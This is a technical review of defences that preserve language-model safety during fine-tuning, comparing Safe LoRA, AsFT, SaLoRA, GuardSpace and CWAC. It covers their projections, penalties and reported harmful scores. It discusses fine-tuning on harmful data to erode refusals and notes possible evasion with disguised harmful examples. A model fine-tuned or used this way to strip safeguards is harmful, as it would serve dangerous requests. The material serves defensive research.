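The asymmetry is large and appears in all three models. But the comparison uses a direction found by training the model to be harmful, where one would expect safety to fail quickly. It doesn't show that other directions across V are dangerous. Random directions also lie almost entirely across V, and the models in Peng and colleagues' experiments stayed safe after moderate movement along them. A penalty on everything across V will therefore restrain many harmless changes along with the harmful ones.

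Yang and colleagues' other evidence is the angle between V and the harmful updates. They fine-tuned on 10 to 500 harmful examples from four datasets and found an average cosine of 0.00063 between the updates and V, compared with 0.0085 for random directions. They conclude that harmful updates are unusually close to perpendicular to V. But almost any two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular in a space this large. For independent random entries in a single layer with 4,096 rows and columns, the cosine would typically be about 1/4,096, or 0.00024, and it would be smaller still over a whole model. The harmful updates are no closer to perpendicular than unrelated directions would be. The random baseline is surprisingly high, at about 35 times the value expected for a single layer.

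A comparison with benign updates would be more useful. Yang and colleagues say they also derived benign directions, but their table of cosines lists only harmful and random ones. If benign updates are just as close to perpendicular to V, which seems likely, the angle can't distinguish harmful updates from benign ones.

AsFT's exact penalty also doesn't distinguish between moving forward and backward along the alignment direction. The update ΔW = −V returns a layer to its base weights, which undoes its alignment completely, but the penalty is zero because the update lies entirely along V. Safe LoRA's exact projector would leave this update unchanged for the same reason. A low-rank adapter can't reproduce all of −V, but it could reproduce the strongest components.

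### What differs from Safe LoRA besides timing

Yang and colleagues list several differences between the methods. One is that Safe LoRA projects onto the alignment direction, while AsFT constrains movement across it. With a true projector, this isn't a real difference, because keeping CΔW is the same as removing C⊥ΔW. Several others do remain:

| | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Replaces an update with its projection | Shrinks the part across V by an amount that depends on λ and the task |
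| Layers | Only those with a low cosine | Every layer with an adapter |
| Size of the update | Has no effect on the cosine test | Raises the penalty with its square |
| Setting to choose | The threshold τ or the number of layers | The coefficient λ |
| Effect of the substitute when V is small | Nearly deletes the selected updates | Penalises all updates by size |

A cleaner test of timing would apply the same projector to the same layers in two runs, after every step in one and only at the end in the other. Yang and colleagues didn't run this test, but a small calculation can show what to expect.

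### Timing alone, in a model with two weights

This example is an illustration, not an experiment. Take a model with two weights, w = (w₁, w₂), that both start at zero, and let the task loss be

```
L(w) = ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)     H = | 2  1 |     w* = (1, 1)
                                      | 1  1 |
```

The best solution for the task is w*, and H describes how quickly the loss rises as the weights move away from it. Suppose a safety method allows the weights to move only along the first axis.

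The loss is 2.5 at the start. Free training reaches (1, 1), where the loss is zero. Post-hoc repair then sets w₂ back to zero, which gives (1, 0) and a loss of 0.5. Constrained training instead holds w₂ at zero throughout, so it minimises

(w₁ − 1)² − (w₁ − 1) + ½

The minimum is at w₁ = 1.5, where the loss is 0.25. Both solutions obey the same constraint, but constrained training gives half the loss. This is because the off-diagonal 1 in H lets extra movement in w₁ partly replace the missing movement in w₂, so w₁ = 1 is the best choice only when w₂ is also 1.

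The same calculation works for any number of weights. Let the subscript a stand for the allowed directions and f for the forbidden ones, and let f* be the part of w* in the forbidden directions. With H split into the corresponding blocks, the remaining losses are

projected afterwards: ½ f*ᵀ H_ff f*

constrained throughout: ½ f*ᵀ (H_ff − H_fa H_aa⁻¹ H_af) f*

The matrix in brackets is called the Schur complement. The advantage of constrained training is the difference between the two losses:

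½ f*ᵀ H_fa H_aa⁻¹ H_af f*

In the example this is ½ · 1 · ½ · 1 = 0.25. It is never negative, and it is zero when the cross terms H_af are zero. For instance, with H = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], both methods end at (1, 0) with a loss of 0.5, so timing makes no difference.

Yang and colleagues suggest that Safe LoRA loses accuracy because projecting layers separately disrupts features that the layers learned together. In this notation, their claim is about cross terms between layers. The layers that keep their updates were trained alongside updates that projection later removed, and they are not trained again to adjust.

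AsFT uses a soft penalty instead of a strict constraint. Adding λw₂²/2 to the task loss in the example gives

w₂ = 1/(1 + 2λ)

At λ = 1, w₂ is one third and w₁ is four thirds. At λ = 10, w₂ is still about 0.05, so a soft penalty approaches the strict constraint but never reaches it. (AsFT's own formula has no factor of ½, so its λ counts double here.)

### When the allowed direction also carries harm

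The example so far covers only the task. Now let harm be w₂² + 0.2w₁². The safety method has identified w₂, the more harmful direction, but w₁, the direction it allows, also does some harm.

| Solution | (w₁, w₂) | Task loss | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | (0, 0) | 2.5 | 0 |
| Free training | (1, 1) | 0 | 1.2 |
| Projected afterwards | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Constrained throughout | (1.5, 0) | 0.25 | 0.45 |
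| Soft penalty, λ = 1 | (1.33, 0.33) | 0.11 | 0.47 |

Constrained training now does more than twice as much harm as projection, because it compensates for the blocked direction by moving further along the allowed one. A soft penalty doesn't help at any strength, and its lowest harm is 0.43, at λ = 3. If harm were w₂² alone, both projection and constrained training would score zero, and constrained training would be better overall. Applying the constraint during training therefore improves the task gain, but its effect on safety depends on whether the chosen subspace is the right one.

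Constrained training passes through (1, 0), the projected solution, on its way from (0, 0) to (1.5, 0), so one could stop it early and get the same result. With a single allowed axis, the two methods offer the same trade-off between task and harm and differ only in where they stop. If there are many allowed directions, constrained training can also find combinations that projection would miss.

A poorly chosen subspace is a bigger problem when the fine-tuning data include harmful examples, because the model can learn those examples despite the constraint, just as it learns the task.

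The basic argument still holds for real training losses, which aren't quadratic. Constrained training minimises the loss over all permitted updates, including the projected update, so its best solution has a training loss no higher than the projected update's. In practice, the optimiser might not find that solution, and a lower training loss doesn't guarantee higher accuracy on new examples.

### AsFT's own comparison with Safe LoRA

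Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful, for ten epochs with rank-8 LoRA. The tasks were judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST2), sorting news stories by topic (AG News), maths (GSM8K) and following general instructions (AlpacaEval). Each cell below shows the harmful score (here the percentage judged unsafe), then task accuracy. For AlpacaEval, the second number is an AI judge's mean rating on a 100-point scale.

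| Task | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 48.0 / 94.5 | 11.2 / 89.2 | 6.0 / 93.3 |
| AG News | 17.6 / 84.3 | 5.6 / 81.2 | 4.0 / 84.3 |
| GSM8K | 56.0 / 23.8 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 14.4 / 26.0 |
| AlpacaEval | 20.4 / 49.8 | 5.2 / 54.7 | 3.2 / 58.9 |
| Average | 35.5 / 63.1 | 14.5 / 62.2 | 6.9 / 65.6 |

The paper's headline claims are that, averaged over four tasks, AsFT's harmful score is 7.60 points lower than Safe LoRA's and its accuracy is 3.44 points higher. AsFT did better on both measures in every task, but about 70% of the average safety advantage comes from GSM8K. In the other three tasks, its harmful score was 1.6 to 5.2 points lower. The comparison leaves out the aligned model's accuracy before fine-tuning, so readers can't calculate how much fine-tuning improved it.

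When Yang and colleagues varied the share of harmful examples in the AG News data, the accuracy advantage was steadier than the safety advantage:

| Harmful share | Safe LoRA: harmful score | AsFT: harmful score | Safe LoRA: accuracy | AsFT: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4 | 1.6 | 82.9 | 83.0 |
| 5% | 1.6 | 2.0 | 78.6 | 84.3 |
| 10% | 5.6 | 4.0 | 81.2 | 84.3 |
| 15% | 4.2 | 6.8 | 82.2 | 84.5 |
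| 20% | 20.0 | 6.0 | 80.0 | 82.8 |

AsFT was more accurate at every share of harmful data. Its lower average harmful score, 4.08 against 6.76, comes entirely from the last row; on average over the first four rows, Safe LoRA was very slightly safer. On GSM8K, AsFT had the lower harmful score at every share, but its score still reached 20.8% when a fifth of the data was harmful. Yang and colleagues also tried shares of 30% to 60% on AG News, where an average of 19.7% of AsFT's responses were harmful, compared with 25.1% for Safe LoRA and 63.5% for plain LoRA.

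The pattern is similar on other models. With 10% harmful data on AG News, AsFT had a lower harmful score and higher accuracy than Safe LoRA on Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. On GSM8K, Qwen's accuracy was 16 points lower with Safe LoRA than with plain LoRA, but only 3 points lower with AsFT. Llama-3's accuracy fell by about 10 points with Safe LoRA and 2 points with AsFT. Gemma was an exception, with higher accuracy under Safe LoRA (77.0%) than under AsFT (74.2%).

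The accuracy gap between AsFT and Safe LoRA was widest when Yang and colleagues trained all the weights instead of an adapter. On AG News, averaged over four proportions of harmful data, accuracy was 88.3% for AsFT, 72.2% for Safe LoRA and 87.9% for unprotected training. The average harmful score was 5.0% for AsFT and 12.6% for Safe LoRA. AsFT's penalty increased training time by 7.5% and memory use by 8.3%.

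These results fit the prediction that acting during training helps the task, but other differences between the methods could also explain them. Yang and colleagues applied Safe LoRA's projection to 40 layers, the setting they judged best for it, whereas Hsu and colleagues had projected only 7 layers of the same model. Nearly deleting the updates in 40 layers could lower accuracy whenever it was done. However, Yang and colleagues report that AsFT had the better trade-off for every number of projected layers they tried.

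There are also reasons to be cautious about some of the numbers. On clean AG News and GSM8K data, Safe LoRA has exactly the same harmful score and accuracy as plain LoRA, which would be unlikely if Safe LoRA had replaced the updates in 40 layers. For AsFT on GSM8K with 10% harmful data and λ = 1, the main results give a harmful score of 14.4%, but the preprint's test of different λ values gives 3.2%. That difference is larger than most of those between AsFT and Safe LoRA.

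Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested Safe LoRA partly because it edits a finished LoRA model, which let them compare the same model before and after the repair. AsFT needs its own training run, so a comparison with plain LoRA also includes noise from the separate runs.

The ranking also held when Llama Guard 3 was the moderation model, with average harmful scores on AG News of 1.2% for AsFT, 3.8% for Safe LoRA and 18.5% for plain LoRA. AsFT also resisted disguised requests better. Under one such attack, the average attack success rate was 7.0% for AsFT, 15.3% for Safe LoRA and 11.1% for plain LoRA.

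### Whether direction or size does the work

Yang and colleagues varied λ while keeping 10% of the data harmful. Each cell shows the harmful score and then accuracy.

| λ | AG News | GSM8K | SST2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.6 / 84.3 | 56.0 / 26.0 | 48.0 / 94.5 |
| 0.1 | 7.2 / 83.9 | 13.5 / 24.8 | 9.2 / 93.8 |
| 1 | 4.0 / 84.3 | 3.2 / 23.8 | 6.0 / 93.3 |
| 10 | 1.2 / 81.9 | 1.2 / 18.6 | 2.4 / 91.4 |
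| 100 | 0.8 / 74.5 | 0.4 / 15.6 | 1.2 / 89.5 |

AsFT recommends a λ between 0.1 and 10, but at the upper end accuracy on GSM8K falls by more than seven points. An ordinary penalty on the size of the update would produce the same overall pattern. As λ grew, the update would shrink towards zero, and the model would stay closer to its aligned state, keeping its refusals but learning little of the task.

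Yang and colleagues tried to show that direction matters by reversing the penalty to restrict movement along V instead of across it. Harmful scores stayed high at every λ they tried, which they take as evidence that only movement across V is dangerous. But if they used the substitute matrix here too, a simpler explanation is that the penalty was too weak to affect training much, even at λ = 100. The substitute multiplies a typical direction by about 0.001 in the example layer, and squaring that makes the penalty about a million times weaker than a penalty on the whole update. Harmful scores would then stay high whether or not V had anything to do with safety.

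A variant of AsFT for models without a public base version provides similar evidence. It uses harmful data to estimate the harmful directions and steers training away from them. On AG News, averaged over five dataset sizes, it lowered the harmful score from 14.8% to 9.0%, while standard AsFT lowered it to 3.2%. Steering away from the estimated harmful directions thus worked less well than penalising nearly all directions, perhaps because the estimate was poor, or perhaps because most of AsFT's benefit comes from restraining the whole update.

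Training with the penalty λ‖ΔW‖² would test this directly, with λ chosen to give updates of the same size as AsFT's. None of the methods in Yang and colleagues' comparison does this. The nearest is Lisa, which discourages the weights from drifting but also trains on safety examples. The version of Lisa that starts from the aligned model averaged a harmful score of 10.8% and an accuracy of 63.0% over the four tasks. Without using V, it was safer than Safe LoRA and slightly more accurate.

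## Training inside the null space of harmful activations

Safe LoRA and AsFT both rely on the alignment matrix, but neither gives clear evidence that this matrix captures safety in particular. SaLoRA, GuardSpace and CWAC target safety more directly and don't need the base model. They run harmful prompts through the aligned model, record its internal activations, and restrict training so that the model's processing of those prompts changes as little as possible.

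### SaLoRA protects a few output directions

*SaLoRA* (ICLR 2025) begins by training linear probes, which are simple classifiers, on Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations to distinguish harmful prompts with safe responses from benign exchanges. After LoRA fine-tuning, the probes' accuracy fell by more than 10% in every layer. The paper concludes that fine-tuning alters the internal features that trigger refusals.

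SaLoRA tries to keep those features in place. Let X_h hold a layer's inputs for about 300 harmful prompts and safe responses to them. The layer turns these into the outputs WX_h. SaLoRA finds the 32 directions that account for most of these outputs (the top left singular vectors), makes them the columns of a matrix U, and forms a fixed safety module:

C_S = I − UUᵀ

The adapter's update is then C_S·BA, and only B and A are trainable. Since UᵀC_S = 0, the update adds nothing to the layer's output along the 32 protected directions, whatever the values of B and A.

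This differs from the null-space projector introduced earlier, which acts on a layer's inputs. Take the same toy update, and suppose harmful prompts produce outputs along the first coordinate:

```
ΔW = | 4  1 |     C_S = | 0  0 |     C_S·ΔW = | 0  0 |
     | 2  3 |           | 0  1 |              | 2  3 |
```

On the sampled harmful input (1, 0), SaLoRA lets the output shift by (0, 2), whereas the input-side projector reduced that shift to zero. But SaLoRA prevents movement along the protected direction for every input, including ones outside the sample. On (1, 1), for example, the output shifts by (0, 5), which is still zero along that direction. In a real layer with 4,096 outputs, SaLoRA protects the strongest 32 directions, and the output can still change along the other 4,064. The method therefore relies on refusals depending mainly on those 32.

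The safety module also makes training harder. With LoRA's usual starting values, SaLoRA scored below plain LoRA on commonsense reasoning, so it uses a task-specific initialisation. It finds the output directions that the layer uses most on a sample of the task data, then builds the starting adapter from the strongest components of W, with B restricted to those directions. It subtracts C_S·BA from the frozen weights so that training still starts from exactly the aligned model. With the same safety module, this initialisation raised SaLoRA's accuracy above plain LoRA's. The starting point evidently affected how good a solution training found, whereas the quadratic example assumed that constrained training finds the best permitted solution.

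The main safety test used four models fine-tuned for one epoch on Alpaca, a benign dataset. The table shows harmful scores (the percentage of responses that Llama Guard 3 classified as unsafe) for rank-16 adapters.

| Model | Aligned model | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
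| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

SaLoRA was much safer than Safe LoRA on all four models. The test was fairly easy, though, because the safety module was built from 70% of AdvBench and the test prompts came from the other 30%. In a harder test with an adversarial suffix added to the prompts, SaLoRA kept Llama-3.1's harmful score close to the aligned model's. Mistral became safer than it was before fine-tuning, which preserving its original behaviour wouldn't explain. The paper suggests that training may have weakened competing features.

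*SaLoRA* reports task accuracy on eight commonsense reasoning tests with Llama-2-7B-Chat. At rank 16, SaLoRA averaged 62.9% accuracy with a harmful score of 0.0%, while plain LoRA averaged 59.2% with a harmful score of 7.8%. SaLoRA's average accuracy was also higher at ranks 32 and 64. Much of this advantage comes from one test, HellaSwag, where SaLoRA led by 16 to 23 points. Without HellaSwag, the two methods' averages would be about equal at rank 32.

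### GuardSpace puts the projector on the input side

Zhang and colleagues built the null-space projector P for GuardSpace (ICLR 2026). The method has two parts, a special starting point for the adapter and the projector.

For each layer, GuardSpace collects the activations X from a sample of harmful prompts, with one column per token, and computes C = XXᵀ. It then decomposes the product of the layer's weights and C:

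WC = UΣVᵀ

Multiplying by C stretches each input direction according to how strongly the harmful prompts use it. Large singular values in Σ therefore mark the components of W that matter most for those prompts. GuardSpace freezes these components and builds the adapter from the r = 128 components with the smallest singular values:

B = U_r √Σ_r, A = √Σ_r V_rᵀ C⁻¹

The factor C⁻¹ undoes the stretching. If C has no inverse, GuardSpace adds small positive values to its diagonal until it does.

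These formulas simplify in a way that Zhang and colleagues don't mention. Multiplying the decomposition by U_rᵀ on the left gives U_rᵀWC = Σ_r V_rᵀ, so Σ_r V_rᵀC⁻¹ = U_rᵀW, and the starting adapter is

BA = U_r U_rᵀ W

This is the part of W that writes to 128 output directions in which harmful prompts produce very little output. The idea resembles SaLoRA's, but SaLoRA enforces its output directions throughout training, while GuardSpace uses its own only as a starting point.

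To check that these components don't matter for refusals, Zhang and colleagues deleted up to 1,024 of them from each layer without further training. The attack success rate on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions, stayed between 1.8% and 5.2%. The rate rose sharply when they instead chose which components to delete by the smallest singular values of W alone.

The projector P acts during training as well as afterwards. With B₀ and A₀ for the starting values, the layer computes

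W′ + BAP, where W′ = W − B₀A₀P

Before training, this equals W. Training changes B and A, but the layer's inputs still pass through P before reaching them. In the main experiments, the initialisation uses 520 AdvBench prompts and the projector uses 520 prompts from a second set. Zhang and colleagues call this set RealToxicityPrompts, but their citation and download link are for SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of refusals.

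### Why the outputs on sampled prompts stay the same

The columns of Q̂ are the eigenvectors of C with eigenvalue zero, and P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ. For any such eigenvector q,

0 = qᵀCq = qᵀXXᵀq = ‖Xᵀq‖²

A vector of length zero is the zero vector, so Xᵀq = 0. This holds for every column of Q̂, so Q̂ᵀX = 0 and therefore PX = 0. For any trained values of B and A, it follows that

(W′ + BAP)X = W′X = (W − B₀A₀P)X = WX

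The layer's output on the sampled activations is exactly what it was in the aligned model.

The equation above covers one layer and assumes that the layer still receives the same X. The result extends to the whole network by induction. Fine-tuning doesn't change the token embeddings, so the first adapted layer receives its original inputs and, by the equation, produces its original outputs. Everything between that layer and the next adapted one is unchanged, so the next adapted layer also receives its original inputs. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, so the model's final output is unchanged too. This argument requires an exact projector on every matrix that training can alter.

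GuardSpace's guarantee holds only for the activations in X. If these come from the prompts alone, as Zhang and colleagues describe, it covers only the probabilities for the first token of the response. Once the model produces that token, it processes a new position, whose activations may not be in the sample. Adding safe responses to X, as SaLoRA does with its own sample, would extend the guarantee to later tokens, but only along those particular responses.

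For a harmful prompt outside the sample, the update shifts a layer's output by (BA − B₀A₀)Px, where x is the layer's input for that prompt. The shift is small if x lies mostly in directions that the sample already uses. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on contaminated maths data, the harmful score afterwards was 24.8% with a sample of 120 prompts and 4.4% with 220. It stayed between 3.6% and 5.2% for larger samples up to 520.

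There is also a problem with the word "zero". An input space with 4,096 dimensions has room for at most 4,096 independent activations. A sample of 520 prompts with 20 tokens each would give 10,400, and if 4,096 of these were independent, C would have no zero eigenvalues. P would then be the zero matrix, and the adapter could learn nothing. Because GuardSpace clearly does learn, either the activations span fewer dimensions or the code treats very small eigenvalues as zero. In the second case, with ΔW for BA − B₀A₀, the output can change by as much as

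‖ΔW·PX‖_F ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ · √(sum of the eigenvalues treated as zero)

where ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value of ΔW. This bound grows with the size of the update, so longer training could cause more drift even on the sampled prompts. The objection from *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, that training gradually bends back towards sensitive directions, would then regain some of its force. In practice, Zhang and colleagues found that attack success on HEx-PHI stayed near its minimum for the first eight epochs with the projector. Without it, the rate passed 20% after six or seven.

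### GuardSpace's results

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on SST2, AG News and GSM8K, with 10% harmful examples in the data. The table averages the preprint's results over the three tasks. Harmful score is again a percentage, but a different moderation model judged the responses to prompts from BeaverTails.

| Method | Harmful score | Task accuracy | Task gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned model | 2.40% | 35.80% | – |
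| Plain LoRA | 40.53% | 67.53% | 31.7 points |
| Safe LoRA | 17.60% | 64.68% | 28.9 points |
| AsFT | 8.13% | 67.87% | 32.1 points |
| GuardSpace | 2.40% | 69.75% | 34.0 points |

GuardSpace had the lowest harmful score and the largest task gain. The published version adds a fourth task, summarising dialogues, and the pattern is the same. GuardSpace has an average harmful score of 2.70% and an average task score of 64.36%, compared with 8.10% and 62.78% for AsFT. The published version also reports a harmful score of 4.40% for the aligned model instead of 2.40%, although the scores of the fine-tuned models didn't change. GuardSpace therefore either matches the aligned model or slightly beats it, depending on the version, so a difference of two points probably means little.

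The comparison depends heavily on the amount of contamination. The GSM8K results below give harmful score followed by accuracy. The averages above use the setting in the 10% row.

| Harmful share | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (clean) | 8.8 / 24.6 | 8.8 / 24.6 | 2.4 / 23.2 | 2.8 / 26.0 |
| 5% | 40.8 / 27.2 | 22.8 / 22.6 | 7.2 / 24.2 | 1.2 / 28.6 |
| 10% | 56.0 / 23.8 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 14.4 / 26.0 | 3.6 / 28.0 |
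| 15% | 34.0 / 22.4 | 33.2 / 24.2 | 15.8 / 23.2 | 2.8 / 22.4 |
| 20% | 60.0 / 24.6 | 40.8 / 24.0 | 20.8 / 24.8 | 2.4 / 24.4 |

On clean data, GuardSpace and AsFT are equally safe. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 0.4, which suggests 250 test prompts, so 2.4% and 2.8% would differ by one response. As the share of harmful training examples rises, AsFT's score climbs to 20.8%, while GuardSpace's stays below 4%. This fits how the methods work. AsFT's penalty competes with the loss on the harmful examples, which can outweigh it. GuardSpace's projector blocks any change on the sampled activations, so the model can't learn to answer harmful requests that closely resemble the sample. A customer could try to get around this with harmful examples that look different, such as ones in code or another language. The experiment didn't test this, because its harmful examples were a random sample of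 an ordinary harmful corpus.

Plain LoRA's harmful score falls from 56% to 34% and then rises to 60% as contamination increases, so single results can be off by a lot. GuardSpace's consistency across all five rows is better evidence than any single row. Its accuracy advantage is less consistent, since AsFT was slightly more accurate at contamination levels of 15% and 20%.

Accuracy is also hard to compare because the adapters differed in size. GuardSpace used rank-128 adapters, while plain LoRA, Safe LoRA and AsFT used rank 8. If all four methods adapted the same layers, GuardSpace would have had 16 times as many trainable parameters as each of the others.

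Zhang and colleagues present the baselines as part of their own study and list the settings. But their results for plain LoRA, Safe LoRA and AsFT on these three tasks are identical to those in Yang and colleagues' AsFT paper, so they may have reused the earlier numbers. Either way, the comparison isn't independent. Zhang and colleagues also name SaLoRA as a baseline but leave it out of the tables. In an appendix, they say they tried to reproduce it and its results were consistently below those of every other baseline. They give no figures, so readers can't tell whether SaLoRA did worse on safety, accuracy or both. Those figures would have been useful because SaLoRA is the method most similar to GuardSpace, and its own paper reports much better safety than Safe LoRA's.

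GuardSpace's results on other models are good but less uniform. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K. On average, GuardSpace had a harmful score of 7.6% and an accuracy of 64.6%, compared with 11.7% and 60.3% for Safe LoRA and 13.2% and 62.5% for AsFT. On Mistral, Safe LoRA was about as safe as GuardSpace. On Gemma, every method lowered accuracy from the aligned model's 77.2%, and GuardSpace lowered it more than Safe LoRA or AsFT did, to 70.2%.

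### The projector provides most of the safety

Zhang and colleagues also removed each part of GuardSpace in turn. Each cell again gives harmful score and then accuracy.

| Starting adapter | Projector | Llama-2, GSM8K | Mistral, GSM8K | Mistral, AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero (plain LoRA) | No | 56.0 / 23.8 | 60.0 / 40.6 | 54.8 / 87.1 |
| Zero | Yes | 5.2 / 26.2 | 14.8 / 43.6 | 16.4 / 86.6 |
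| Least safety-relevant | No | 52.0 / 28.6 | 61.6 / 50.8 | 57.6 / 90.2 |
| Least safety-relevant | Yes | 3.6 / 28.0 | 12.4 / 49.0 | 11.6 / 88.3 |

Removing the projector raised the harmful score on Llama-2 from 3.6% to 52.0%, almost as high as plain LoRA's, so the special starting point did little for safety on its own. This makes sense because freezing the safety-relevant components doesn't stop the adapter from learning something that cancels them. The starting point mostly improved accuracy. With it in place, adding the projector lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 1.9 points in these three settings. On Llama-2 with AG News, the projector lowered accuracy by 6.1 points (from 91.7% to 85.6%) and the harmful score from 58.8% to 2.4%.

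GuardSpace, unlike AsFT's penalty, allows updates as large as the task requires, provided they avoid the directions used by the sampled harmful activations. Accuracy falls only slightly, which suggests that most of the changes required for these tasks lie outside those directions.

### Why CWAC adds an activation constraint

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that constraining weights isn't enough. Consider a layer with output y = f(Wh), where h is its input and f is applied to each entry separately. If fine-tuning changes the weights by ΔW and the input by Δh, then to a first approximation the output changes by

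Δy ≈ f′(W₀h₀) ⊙ (W₀Δh + ΔW·h₀)

Here W₀ and h₀ are the original values, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. A null-space projector removes ΔW·h₀ for the sampled prompts, but the layer still passes on any change Δh from earlier layers. Constraining only the activations can hold Δh near zero on some reference prompts while ΔW changes how the layer responds to other prompts. Peng and colleagues conclude that both constraints are necessary.

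This claim is too strong in general. If every trained matrix has an exact projector, the induction above makes Δh zero on the sampled prompts, so layers have no change to pass on. The argument does apply to prompts outside the sample and to CWAC (Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints), which Peng and colleagues propose. CWAC trains all of the model's weights but projects only one matrix in each protected block, the one that writes the feed-forward network's output. The attention weights can change freely, so Δh generally isn't zero even on sampled prompts.

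CWAC's projection may also be less exact than GuardSpace's. It keeps every eigenvector whose eigenvalue is below a threshold, and its algorithm projects the gradient before passing it to the optimiser, AdamW. AdamW rescales each entry separately, which can turn the step out of the permitted subspace. For example, if the only permitted direction is (1, 2), a projected gradient of (1, 2) becomes a first step of roughly (1, 1). Projecting the finished step would avoid this, and one passage in the CWAC paper describes doing so. GuardSpace doesn't have this problem because P is part of the layer, so the update avoids the sampled activations however the optimiser changes B and A.

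For the activation constraint, Peng and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a dense activation vector as a small number of active features. They select the 100 features most closely tied to refusals and record their values in the aligned model. Each training step then also runs a batch of harmful prompts and adds a penalty to the task loss:

task loss + λ · mean squared distance of the features from their original values

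They set λ to 0.5. Training the autoencoder took about 6.5 hours on one GPU, but it only has to be done once per aligned model.

The main tests used 5,000 benign examples from each of SST2, AG News and GSM8K. Each cell shows average harmful score (a percentage), then accuracy.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | AsFT | CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 52.5 / 85.0 | 18.9 / 78.1 | 10.8 / 85.1 |
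| Llama-3-8B | 66.0 / 87.2 | 17.6 / 73.8 | 9.8 / 87.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 64.5 / 85.8 | 33.7 / 74.3 | 24.2 / 85.6 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42.2 / 90.7 | 29.5 / 86.4 | 10.1 / 91.6 |

CWAC was safer than AsFT on every model and about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning. The comparison doesn't include GuardSpace, SaLoRA or Safe LoRA, and its scores can't be compared with GuardSpace's because the training and test prompts differ. Ordinary fine-tuning gave Llama-2 an accuracy of 70.8% on GSM8K in this comparison, while plain LoRA on clean data gave 24.6% in Zhang and colleagues' tests. The ordinary fine-tuning trained all the weights on five times as much data, which should help, but the gap is still surprisingly large.

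Contamination weakened CWAC more than it weakened GuardSpace. On SST2 with Llama-2, CWAC's harmful score rose from 10.5% with 5% harmful data to 22.6% with 20% and 30.8% with 50%. AsFT's score was higher throughout, rising from 38.5% to 45.8%. On GSM8K with Llama-3, CWAC's score stayed between 7.8% and 10.0% when 5% to 20% of the data was harmful.

The experiment most relevant to the claim about coupling tests each constraint alone. The averages below are calculated from the three task scores, because two of the averages Peng and colleagues print don't match those scores. For example, they print an average harmful score of 17.8% for the weight constraint alone on Llama-2, but the three task scores average 14.5%.

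| Model | Weights only | Activations only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 14.5 / 80.1 | 19.6 / 82.9 | 12.8 / 84.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.1 / 81.0 | 19.7 / 80.5 | 10.9 / 85.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 19.3 / 82.2 | 31.9 / 82.2 | 23.8 / 86.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.0 / 82.8 | 20.0 / 82.5 | 10.1 / 87.7 |

The weight constraint alone accounts for most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, whose harmful scores in this experiment ranged from 49% to 65%. Adding the activation constraint lowered the score by 6 to 7 points on Llama-3 and Gemma and by less than 2 on Llama-2, but raised it by more than 4 on Mistral. It therefore seems useful for some models but not necessary for all. Using both constraints also gave higher accuracy than using either one alone or neither, which is odd because adding a constraint can't improve the best achievable training loss. It might reduce overfitting, but noise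 or more careful tuning of the full method could also explain the gain.

### The same projector on a finished adapter

GuardSpace's projector offers an unusually clean way to test whether timing matters, because it works on any LoRA adapter. Suppose ordinary training has produced B and A. Replacing A with AP keeps the adapter's shape, and on the sampled activations

(W + BAP)X = WX

GuardSpace gets the same guarantee by applying P throughout training. The choice of when P is applied could then affect only task accuracy and the responses that the guarantee doesn't cover, such as those to new harmful prompts.

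None of the papers on SaLoRA, GuardSpace and CWAC reports a comparison between applying the projector during training and applying it afterwards. Zhang and colleagues came close when they trained an adapter from zero with the projector, which gave a harmful score of 5.2% and an accuracy of 26.2% on GSM8K, compared with 56.0% and 23.8% for plain LoRA. They could have multiplied a plain adapter of the same rank by the projector, P, and tested it again, which would have taken one matrix multiplication per layer and no further training. Apart from noise between runs, any difference from 5.2% and 26.2% would have measured the effect of timing. Their comparison with Safe LoRA doesn't isolate this effect because Safe LoRA uses a different matrix, applies it to the outputs and changes only some of the layers.

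The quadratic example suggests that training under the projector should give higher task accuracy than applying it afterwards, though the advantage might be modest because P reduces accuracy only slightly. It is unclear which method would be safer, especially with contaminated data. An adapter projected afterwards hasn't learned to fit the harmful examples through the remaining directions, so it could be safer on new harmful prompts. If it also kept most of its accuracy, a provider could let customers train however they liked and apply the projector at the end.

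## Protecting safety when all weights are trained

GuardSpace's projector is part of the adapter, but ordinary full training has no adapter and changes W directly, so a safety constraint must act on the training steps or the weights. SPF and SafeGrad filter the gradient before each step, while SN-Tune and WSR-Tune freeze some weights and train the rest.

### SPF filters the task gradient

*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma et al., 2026) proposes safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF). At each training step, SPF computes a task gradient, g_u, from a batch of 64 customer examples. It also computes a safety gradient, g_s, from a single example in which a user asks how to bypass safety checks and the model declines.

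A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, so plain gradient descent changes the weights by −η·g_u, where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, this changes the safety loss by

−η⟨g_s, g_u⟩

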